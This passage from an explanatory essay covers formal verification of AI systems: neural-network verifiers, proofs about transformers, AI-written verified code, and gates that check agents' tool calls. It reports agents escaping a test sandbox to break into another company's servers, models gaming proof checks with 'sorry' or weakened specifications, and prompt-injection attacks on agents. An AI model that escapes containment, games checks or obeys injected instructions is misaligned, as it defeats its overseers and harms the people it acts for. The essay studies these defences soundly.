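Busy beavers show the same thing on a larger scale. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of its size. Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard containment would be. No procedure can identify them at every size, and in 2016 about 40 five-state programs still had no proof that they would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case, with a proof checked in Rocq. The general problem is still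 undecidable, and larger sizes remain open.

Writing a system in a general programming language doesn't rule out verifying it either. The verified code of seL4 is in C, a language in which people can also write HaltHarm. Omohundro answers the halting-problem objection by saying that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their own systems to be verifiable. If a program is too hard to prove safe, they can write a different one that does the same job.

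Suppose the AI inside the pump is as general as Alfonseca and colleagues assume and contains program Q, which simulates P and proposes 50 units if P stops. It may be impossible to determine whether the AI will ever make this proposal, but nobody needs to know, because the gate would refuse it. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more strictly than safety requires, because their controller must allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A controller that blocks some harmless programs can still be safe.

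This works only if the AI has no way around the gate. Kang and Kim describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and broke into servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. With a gate, verifiers need to check whether it covers every route to harm, which is easier than working out what the AI will do. This check is simple for a motor with one control wire, but for an AI that gives advice to millions of people, even listing the routes may be very hard.

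### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

Engineers already use verifiers that leave some programs undecided. Pérez-Acle mentions eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Neither this verifier nor proof-carrying code conflicts with the theorems, because both reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound verifier for his safety rule must fail to verify infinitely many safe programs.

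This limit may matter little in practice, because the missed programs may be ones that nobody wants. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. His sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe, without error. He also generated 2.2 million longer random programs, and all the unsafe ones broke the rule within 128 steps. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

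Random programs of at most 24 instructions are a poor guide to the software of an advanced AI, which may well be an adversary. But an adversary gains nothing by submitting a program that a sound verifier can't verify, because the operator can refuse to run it. Refusing programs makes the AI less useful, and the loss could be large if the verifier rejected most of the programs that people needed.

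Some requirements are harder to certify than others. Any violation of the rule "never exceed 10 units" shows up after finitely many steps. For the rule "always answer eventually", Pérez-Acle shows that no method can confirm compliance for every program that obeys it, and none can confirm a violation for every program that breaks it. Someone who has waited an hour for an answer can't tell whether the program is stuck or just slow. Designers can often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. If the pump must respond within five seconds, anyone can observe that a response is late.

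### When finite is still too large

Listing every state that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can reach would always settle whether it is safe. But a system with just 300 bits of state has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe to check them all. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems that need no more than about 2⁸⁰ checks, which is still more than a million billion billion.

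No shortcut works for every program either. Pérez-Acle considers a checker that must decide whether a program will break a rule within its first T steps. Someone can write a short program that runs the checker on its own code and breaks the rule if the checker approves it. A checker that answers well before T steps will be wrong about this program. So a checker that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program for all T steps. He tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, and only the one that simulated the whole run got them right.

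Again, this limit applies to handling *every* program. Particular programs may have structure that makes a short proof possible. For example, suppose a 300-bit counter starts at zero, goes up by two at each step, and wraps round to zero when it is full. It passes through 2²⁹⁹ different numbers, but we can prove in one line that it never holds an odd one, because adding two never changes the last bit. If each step instead scrambles all 300 bits with a good cipher, there may be no practical way to find out whether the counter ever reaches a particular number except to follow the steps, because this system, though the same size, has no obvious property that every step preserves.

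### Does a trained network have enough structure?

The pump's gate is easy to verify because its programmer built it around a stored total. Nobody designs a neural network's internals this way. Training adjusts the network's numbers until it performs well, but doesn't favour networks that can be verified with a short proof unless developers make it do so. The number of possible inputs is also enormous. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length.

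Networks do have some mathematical structure, though. Many are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. While each unit stays on the same side of zero, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking these linear regions instead of individual inputs. One region can contain a vast number of inputs, so this may save a lot of work. But 300 units, each on one side of zero or the other, allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Many can't occur for any input, and a proof can sometimes deal with many regions at once. How large a network people can verify therefore depends on how far such methods can cut the number of cases, which the theorems of logic don't determine.

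## How much can be proved about a neural network itself?

A network verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead of trying them one at a time. The user chooses a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the pump, the set might contain every heart rate from 30 to 50, with all other readings in their usual ranges, and the condition might be that the proposed dose is at most 4 units. The verifier then works out limits on the value of each neuron, layer by layer. If the limits on the output satisfy the condition, the network obeys it for every input in the set.

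### Bounds and cases

The limits are often looser than they need to be. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value at each point. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) each lie between 0 and 1, which gives y ≤ 2. But the two units can never both be positive, so the true maximum is 1. The method's bound is too high because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same a and b.

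Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If a is at least b, the second unit is zero and y = a − b. Otherwise, the first unit is zero and y = b − a. In both cases y is at most 1. A network with n such pairs can need 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a million for 20 pairs.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. For any x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

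y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

Here a and b cancel, so the verifier gets the exact answer without splitting anything. But straight lines don't fit a ReLU perfectly, and the gaps can add up over many layers. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods "can make stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but says they work well in practice.

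The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines lines with splitting, an approach called branch and bound. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound. If that isn't enough, it picks a unit, splits it into positive and negative cases, and recalculates the bounds for each. It continues until it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the condition, or run out of time.

### From aircraft to photographs

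Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early landmark, in 2017. It was an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the situation, 300 ReLU units, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice.

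Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and some never finished. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes how other researchers reformulated the problem as constrained optimisation, which also took a lot of computation, and then tried passing sets of values through the network. In the field's 2026 annual competition, three tools completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Some of the improvement comes from running on graphics processors.

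Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. Its results varied widely between sets of questions:

| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) in each | Proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
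|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small image | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

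These rates depend heavily on how people chose the questions. For the vision transformers and the 100-class images, for example, the proposers left out cases that a simple method could already prove. The rates also depend on the size of the input set, and some of the VGG16 questions let only a single pixel change.

Most of the image questions concern robustness, meaning whether the label of one particular picture stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. A proof for one picture doesn't cover any other. In the vision transformer questions, each pixel can change by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

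Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but training for robustness to larger input changes makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way to sort small images into ten classes. When trained for robustness to pixel changes of up to 2/255, it labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label was robust for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

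No method is likely to be fast on every network, because any logic puzzle of a standard hard type can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. But problems that are hard in theory are often manageable at the sizes tested in the competition, which included 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them.

Two researchers built Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. When a tool finds a violation, it must supply the offending input, which anyone can check by running it through the network. But when a tool reports a proof, the organisers accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

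### Certificates that a network finds

A controller acts again and again, so showing that each action is reasonable isn't enough. One must also show that no series of actions leads to danger. Engineers do this with a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

1. The number is zero or less in every starting state.
2. It is above zero in every unsafe state.
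3. If it is zero or less now, it will still be zero or less after the next step.

By induction, the system can never become unsafe.

In a simplified model of a patient on the pump, the body clears half of the drug each hour and the pump then adds at most 10 units. Suppose any level x above 20 units is dangerous, and take x − 20 as the barrier function. Its value is −20 for a patient who starts with no drug in the body. If the level is at most 20 now, an hour later it is at most 20/2 + 10 = 20. The level therefore never exceeds 20 units, however the AI chooses its doses.

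A Lyapunov function instead shows that a system settles at a target state. The function is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Further technical conditions keep it from levelling off above zero. If the pump stops, the drug level halves every hour, so the level itself is a Lyapunov function.

For a drone with many interacting variables, nobody may be able to guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second network to supply one. A verifier then checks the conditions over a whole region of states. If it finds a state where a condition fails, researchers can use that state for further training. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on the final check.

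The 2026 competition included 12 networks of this kind, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for systems described by two to six variables. α,β-CROWN proved half of them correct and found violations in the rest. It also settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simulated drone, proving 68. Another small network, trained to imitate the physics, simulated the drone's motion, so the proofs are about that imitation.

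The checker in these cases is a full network verifier, which is much larger than the few-hundred-line proof checker Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. When the certificate is an ordinary formula, existing proof tools can check it. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates and an SMT solver or Lean checks them.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. At each position in a text, attention calculates how much to draw on each of the other available positions. To do this, it multiplies calculated values by one another and takes exponentials. Straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU.

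The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers, and their proposers had simplified them to make verification easier. The models labelled only about 60% of test images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of the 200 questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result is hard to assess because the proposers had removed the images for which they could find a violation, so the set would rarely expose a false claim of proof. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect.

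Leading language models are much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026), about 20,000 times as many as VGG16 and 37 million times as many as the larger of the vision transformers. Going by the model card *Kimi K3*, only 104 billion are active at a time, but a verifier would also have to consider which ones an input might activate.

Memory is one immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools need to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of their bounds on a single graphics processor. The paper adapts methods from training large models to spread the work across several processors. More memory lets a verifier handle a larger network but doesn't make its bounds tighter.

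Other researchers are working on the bounds. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) verifies many robustness properties that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grows with the depth of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about a transformer's internal workings. Researchers often notice that some part of a model does a particular job on one input, and this method can prove that it does the same job on every input in a small surrounding region. The method approximates the whole stack of blocks at once, because passing the bounds through one block after another failed after a single layer.

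A third line of work replaces the transformer with a simpler mathematical object. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates transformers to weighted automata, classical machines that assign numbers to strings of symbols. It uses a statistical test of whether two such models produce the same distribution of outputs, which gives weaker assurance than a proof. The paper also notes that existing approaches to verifying language models mainly use probing and testing.

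### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof about small regions can't establish how often a model is right overall. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a statement about all inputs by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that people can follow.

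They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the team could run them all and find the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. They could then compare the accuracy a proof guaranteed with the true accuracy.

The networks use a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so the largest usually dominates, and they copy whatever they attend to.

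Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem about a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a score. It states that, for any weights, the score is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The second part is a record of running the program on one particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetical operations in the run. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

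| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group cases together and assume the worst in each group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of how attention works | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

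The second strategy works because if one of these networks is right on certain simpler sequences related to an input, it must also be right on the input itself. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The other two strategies shorten the proof much less and lose far more.

The losses come from whatever the explanation leaves out, because a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts do as much damage as they could. For example, Gross and colleagues found that they could replace each of several tables of numbers in the attention calculation with a much simpler one that introduced only a small error. The combined errors hardly mattered in practice. But when the proof assumed that they combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee useless.

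They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up. If so, a network could be reliable without there being a short proof that it is. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about what errors typically do.

Later work has reached somewhat harder tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It covers a type of layer that the first study left out, and aims for bounds that require computation that grows with the number of parameters *plus* the number of inputs, rather than with their product. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck in applying the method to larger models was that people still wrote the proofs by hand. AI may well remove that bottleneck, since it now writes formal proofs,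 but there may not always be a short proof to find.

### Bounding what a language model will answer

Another approach uses the model's output probabilities without trying to explain its internals. Given a prompt and the response so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound the chance that a response breaks a rule.

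Their program keeps a tree of possible responses. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token. When a response is complete, a separate program labels it acceptable or not. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.90, the unacceptable ones 0.03, and the unexplored ones 0.07. The chance of an acceptable response must then lie between 0.90 and 0.97, and further exploration can only narrow that range.

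Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, checking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as one based on random sampling did. So size alone doesn't rule out proofs about a language model.

Proving a prompt safe is harder than proving it risky. If a response must be acceptable at least 99% of the time, the program can show that a prompt is risky by finding bad responses with a total probability just over 1%. To show that it is safe, the program must find acceptable responses with a total probability of at least 99%, and long answers can spread that probability over an enormous number of wordings. Each result also covers only one prompt. For claims about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues go back to sampling, which gives statistical confidence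 instead of proof.

### What would it mean to prove that a model does not deceive?

All these methods require a precise statement of what is to be proved. Image robustness can be stated precisely, although it is only a stand-in for recognising images correctly. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so their guarantees are relative to the checking program the user chooses.

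The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far a provable condition can be from the one people care about. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its designers took a question, generated variations on it, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They took the smallest box containing all those lists, and set the task of proving that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof doesn't show that the box contains every way of asking the question, or that the chatbot will answer honestly.

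Deception is harder still to define. Suppose the pump's AI tells a nurse, "The last dose was 4 units", when it was 6. That may be a lie, or the AI may have received a faulty reading. The response is the same in both cases, so no program that checks only the response can distinguish them. Even a true statement can deceive, for instance if the AI leaves out that the patient has had the same drug by mouth.

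A definition of deception in terms of the network's weights and internal values would have to specify which patterns count as the network representing the dose as 6 while trying to make the nurse believe something else. Researchers have not agreed on such a definition. One could train a lie detector on the network's internal values and prove that it flags nothing for a range of inputs, but the theorem would cover only the detector's output. Without a better definition, even a verifier that could handle trillions of parameters would have no theorem about deception to prove.

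People can state narrower rules exactly, such as the pump's 4-unit limit at low heart rates. But adding a line to the gate to refuse proposals that break such a rule is much easier than verifying the network. Wadhwa and colleagues want guarantees about the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a filter like this. However, the same person could also retrain the model, and the guarantee would not carry over to the new weights.

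## Can the code and actions an AI produces be proved correct instead?

A guarantee about a program still holds after somebody retrains the network that wrote it, unlike a guarantee about the network itself. Many researchers therefore leave the network unverified and instead check the programs it writes or the actions it takes, such as sending an email.

### Proof-carrying code

Programmers had to run code from untrusted people long before language models wrote any. Outside programs run faster inside the core of an operating system (the kernel), but a faulty or hostile one could damage everything else there. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code to solve this problem, and Tegmark and Omohundro later based their plan on it.

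Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, from 1997, gives the details:

1. Whoever will run the program (the consumer) publishes the rules, including what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
2. A fixed procedure goes through the program's instructions and calculates one logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the rules.
3. The program's author proves the statement and attaches the proof.
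4. The consumer calculates the statement again from the program it received, checks that the proof really proves it, and then runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

The recalculation in step 4 stops the author from getting a dangerous program accepted with a valid proof of something else. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too, so the consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the program.

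Necula's main example was a short machine-level program that adds up a list of numbers. Its author has to supply a claim that holds at the start of every pass through the loop, and the proof shows that each pass preserves it, as in the induction for the pump's gate. The theorem guarantees that the code reads only permitted memory and returns a whole number, but not that the number is the right total, because the rules didn't require that.

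### From a specification to an accepted program

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "vericoding" for having a language model write a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. One task in the benchmark is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires that the result contain only zeros and ones and represent the sum of the two inputs.

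Suppose a hospital wants an AI to write the pump's gate this way. People set the specification that no clock hour's total may exceed 10 units. The AI's first program compares each dose with 10 and ignores earlier doses. Its proof gets stuck because it has to show that total + dose ≤ 10 from only the facts that the total and the dose are each at most 10. If both are 6, the sum is 12. The proof assistant returns the unproved step as an error message. The AI changes the program to compare total + dose with 10, adjusts the proof and resubmits, and the kernel accepts the new proof. If the AI couldn't find a proof for a correct program, it could rewrite the program in a form that was easier to prove correct.

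A model that can't prove the theorem may try to pass the check without a proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. Other verifiers let a programmer assume something false, from which anything can be proved. A model might also replace the specification with one that any program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues wrote a script to catch such tricks, and they kept the model from editing the specification.

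### How often models succeed

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, drawn from programming exercises, the documentation of mathematical software and earlier benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in Dafny, a language built for verification; Rust, with the Verus verifier; and Lean. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for a difficult set about arithmetic on very large numbers.

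| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The first column, which people usually quote, is for nine models working in parallel. The programs were typically under 100 lines, and success became less likely as they got longer. The team inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so some of these proofs established less than intended.

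Models did better when they received a finished program and only had to prove it correct. On 782 such tasks in Dafny, the best model scored 68% in June 2024, and by 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89%. At least one model succeeded on each of 96% of the tasks, but 89% is the fairer comparison with 68% because both are scores for a single model.

Dafny and Verus hand much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to guide the proof itself. This puts Lean at a disadvantage when a model gets only a few tries. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) cites a test of the same 77 problems in all three, in which Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. A system designed to search for proofs step by step solved 62.3% of the same problems in Lean. The low scores in Lean seem to have had more to do with how people used the models than with the language.

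Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reports a still larger improvement. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark when it could make up to 50 calls per task and search Lean's mathematical library. This result isn't directly comparable with the original 27%, because it covers only some of the tasks and allows many more attempts. When Yao repeated the original procedure with newer models, without extended reasoning, the leading American ones scored about the same as their predecessors. So most of the gain probably came from letting the model look things up and try again. Yao concludes that researchers now need harder tests based on modern software.

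### Proofs about real software

*AutoSpec* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks do not systematically test AI on the code that people actually run. It therefore starts with real Rust programs and translates them into Lean with Aeneas, a conventional tool, so that nobody has to rely on an AI's translation. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) took a similar approach with cryptographic code already in production. They took the definitions of what the code should compute from existing libraries of formal cryptography and used two commercial AI systems to find the proofs.

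A better-known example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. In a May 2026 talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib from C to Lean, passed the test suite, and proved this theorem:

for all data smaller than 1 gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

A June presentation by Lean (2026) gives a version without the fixed size limit. The caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it.

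The theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it with these two functions loses nothing. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because it doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is smaller or that other programs can read it. People still depend on tests for those properties. The theorem also covers only data that came from the compressor, not malformed files that an attacker might send to the decompressor. It applies to the Lean version, so it gives no guarantee for the C library that most computers use.

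### What a very large proof costs

Software with millions of lines may need proofs of similar length. The 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives some idea of what AI can do at that scale, though it isn't about software. Anthropic reports that dozens of copies of its model Claude worked on the proof for 11 days in August 2026 and produced about six billion output tokens. People occasionally hinted at priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

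The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others. An agent could then prove one statement by assuming the ones it relied on, while other agents proved those. Agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several that were false. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas.

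Even a hundred agents working day and night for 11 days would amount to only three agent-years, whereas people spent about 20 work-years on the Kepler conjecture. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ, but Fermat's Last Theorem was no easier a target, since mathematicians had expected its formalisation to take years.

Outsiders need expensive hardware to check a proof of this size. The platform had checked each theorem separately, so the team also had to rebuild everything as a single project to make sure that the parts fitted together. A full build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gibibytes of memory. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, that his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 cores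 and about 500 GB of memory.

Maintenance may matter more for software. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed and 5,672 needed individual repair. A proved theorem can stay as it is, but people update programs constantly, and each update may break proofs. AI can also do the repairs, so maintenance is ongoing work but not necessarily an obstacle.

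### Checking actions before they happen

AI agents affect the world mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to make a payment or delete a file. A checker can inspect each call before it runs.

Suppose the pump's gate also enforces the 4-unit limit for heart rates below 50. Here is what it does with four proposals in the same clock hour:

| Heart rate | Total so far | Proposed dose | Result |
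|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 3 | Released |
| 70 | 3 | 8 | Refused, because the total would be 11 |
| 46 | 3 | 5 | Refused, because the heart rate is low |
| 46 | 3 | 4 | Released; the total is now 7 |

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches how to combine a series of such checks into one certificate. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before it, and a postcondition, which must be true after it. For the pump, the precondition is that the dose obeys both rules, and the postcondition is that the new total equals the old total plus the dose. The certificate records that both conditions held at every step and that each step began in the state where the previous one ended.

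People can easily see what the gate guarantees when it has only two rules. A realistic policy for a computer agent has many more, and they may interact in unexpected ways. The policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. A language model helped write an inductive proof in Lean that seven safety properties hold after any finite sequence of actions the policy allows. If a policy has a flaw, the same method can instead produce a sequence of allowed actions that leads to a bad state.

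### Results with language-model agents

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy itself. A user describes the restriction in ordinary language. The model turns it into a short Python program and a set of formal conditions, asks the user about anything ambiguous, and runs tests. A conventional verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the conditions, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. Once verified, the program checks every action the agent proposes.

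The team tested VeriGuard against four kinds of attack, including malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. For an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time on average without a defence and never with VeriGuard. With VeriGuard, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks, compared with 42.1% when under attack without a defence.

These results provide little evidence about whether the proof helps, though. A simpler defence, in which a language model checked whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. And when Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof might still help against attacks outside the benchmark, but this experiment couldn't show that.

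VeriGuard's results depended heavily on how it responded to a violation. When it ended the task, the agent completed no tasks. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call and asking for a new plan gave the best results.

VeriGuard's proof doesn't cover the language model that reads the agent's output and fills in the values the policy needs. If that model read a dose of 10 units as 1.0, a verified policy would approve the wrong dose. The pump's gate avoids this problem because it receives the same number that it sends to the motor.

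*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something. None of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped went through, as one would expect of any working gate. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that could easily be chance. When it refused without explanation, they completed 68.9%. The guard's effect on completion also varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

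### A proof with every action

A rule checker has to decide immediately whether to allow an action, so its rules must be simple, and their author has to foresee every way that a permitted action could do harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car. It is easy to say that the car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating or braking would cause a crash.

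They therefore apply Necula's idea to single actions. The agent must send a Lean proof with each tool call, showing that the agreed conditions will hold throughout the operation. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is valid. This resembles Dalrymple's gatekeeper, except that the agent has to find the proof.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip. The AI may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the AI can't prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. Later, a fraudulent email tells it to send the passport to another address, and this fails because it can't prove that the address is the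 consulate's. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the commission or the fraud. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any agent, even a malicious one, provided that the Airlock isolates it properly and the tool descriptions are accurate.

Letting an agent submit proofs can also make it more useful. The pump's gate blocks any dose above 10 units. With a proof, the AI might be able to give 12 units to a patient with no drug in the body, by showing from the previous section's patient model that the level would stay below the danger threshold of 20. But the hospital would then depend on the patient model as well as on simple addition.

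### Harms that get past the checker

Checks on actions work best when the harm is recognisable from the action and the current state, as with an overdose, an overspent budget or a file sent to a stranger.

Text is harder, because it can do harm without any tool call. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into verified gates. In a standard test of attacks on agents, its gate let no malicious action through on tasks in the messaging program Slack, but the benchmark still counted 10.5% of attacks on one model as successful. Such gaps arise partly because the benchmark counts some actions that an agent only attempted, and partly because some attackers only want the agent to write something, which leaves the gate nothing to block. The pump's AI could likewise do harm through text alone, by persuading a nurse to inject another 10 units by hand.

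An agent can also do harm through steps the rules permit. On the travel tasks in the same test, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy didn't forbid this. On the banking tasks, attackers diverted payments to people the user had paid before. With the pump, the AI could give 10 units every hour to a patient who needs only two. The hospital could add a rule for each such case, but only after somebody had thought of it.

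A gate also can't make an AI act. If the pump's AI proposed no pain relief all night, it would break neither rule. Ciliberto and colleagues partly deal with this by withholding payment, which protects the family's money but doesn't ensure that they get their trip. The Airlock holds 300 euros until the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, and refunds the family if this hasn't happened within 30 days.

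Some tools are so flexible that a checker cannot predict what a call to them will do. *LEANGUARD*, for instance, cannot determine the effects of shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Blocking these commands is safe but takes away one of a programming agent's most useful tools.

Other conditions depend on judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", which may be another language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. A hospital could likewise require an expert model to approve each dose as medically appropriate, but the proof would then show only that the model had approved it.

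## How do we know that the specification says what was meant?

The proof correctly shows that the pump's gate follows its rule, but the rule itself is wrong. Suppose the AI proposes 10 units at 9:55 and another 10 at 10:05. The first dose counts towards the hour that began at 9:00 and the second towards the hour that began at 10:00, so neither hour's total exceeds 10. The gate releases both, and the patient gets 20 units in ten minutes.

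In the earlier model of a patient, the drug level halves every hour and anything above 20 units is dangerous. If the drug leaves the body steadily, only about 11% of it goes in those ten minutes, so a patient who had 2 units in the body before 9:55 would have about 20.7 after the second dose. The earlier proof that the level never exceeds 20 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the pump adds drug only once an hour.

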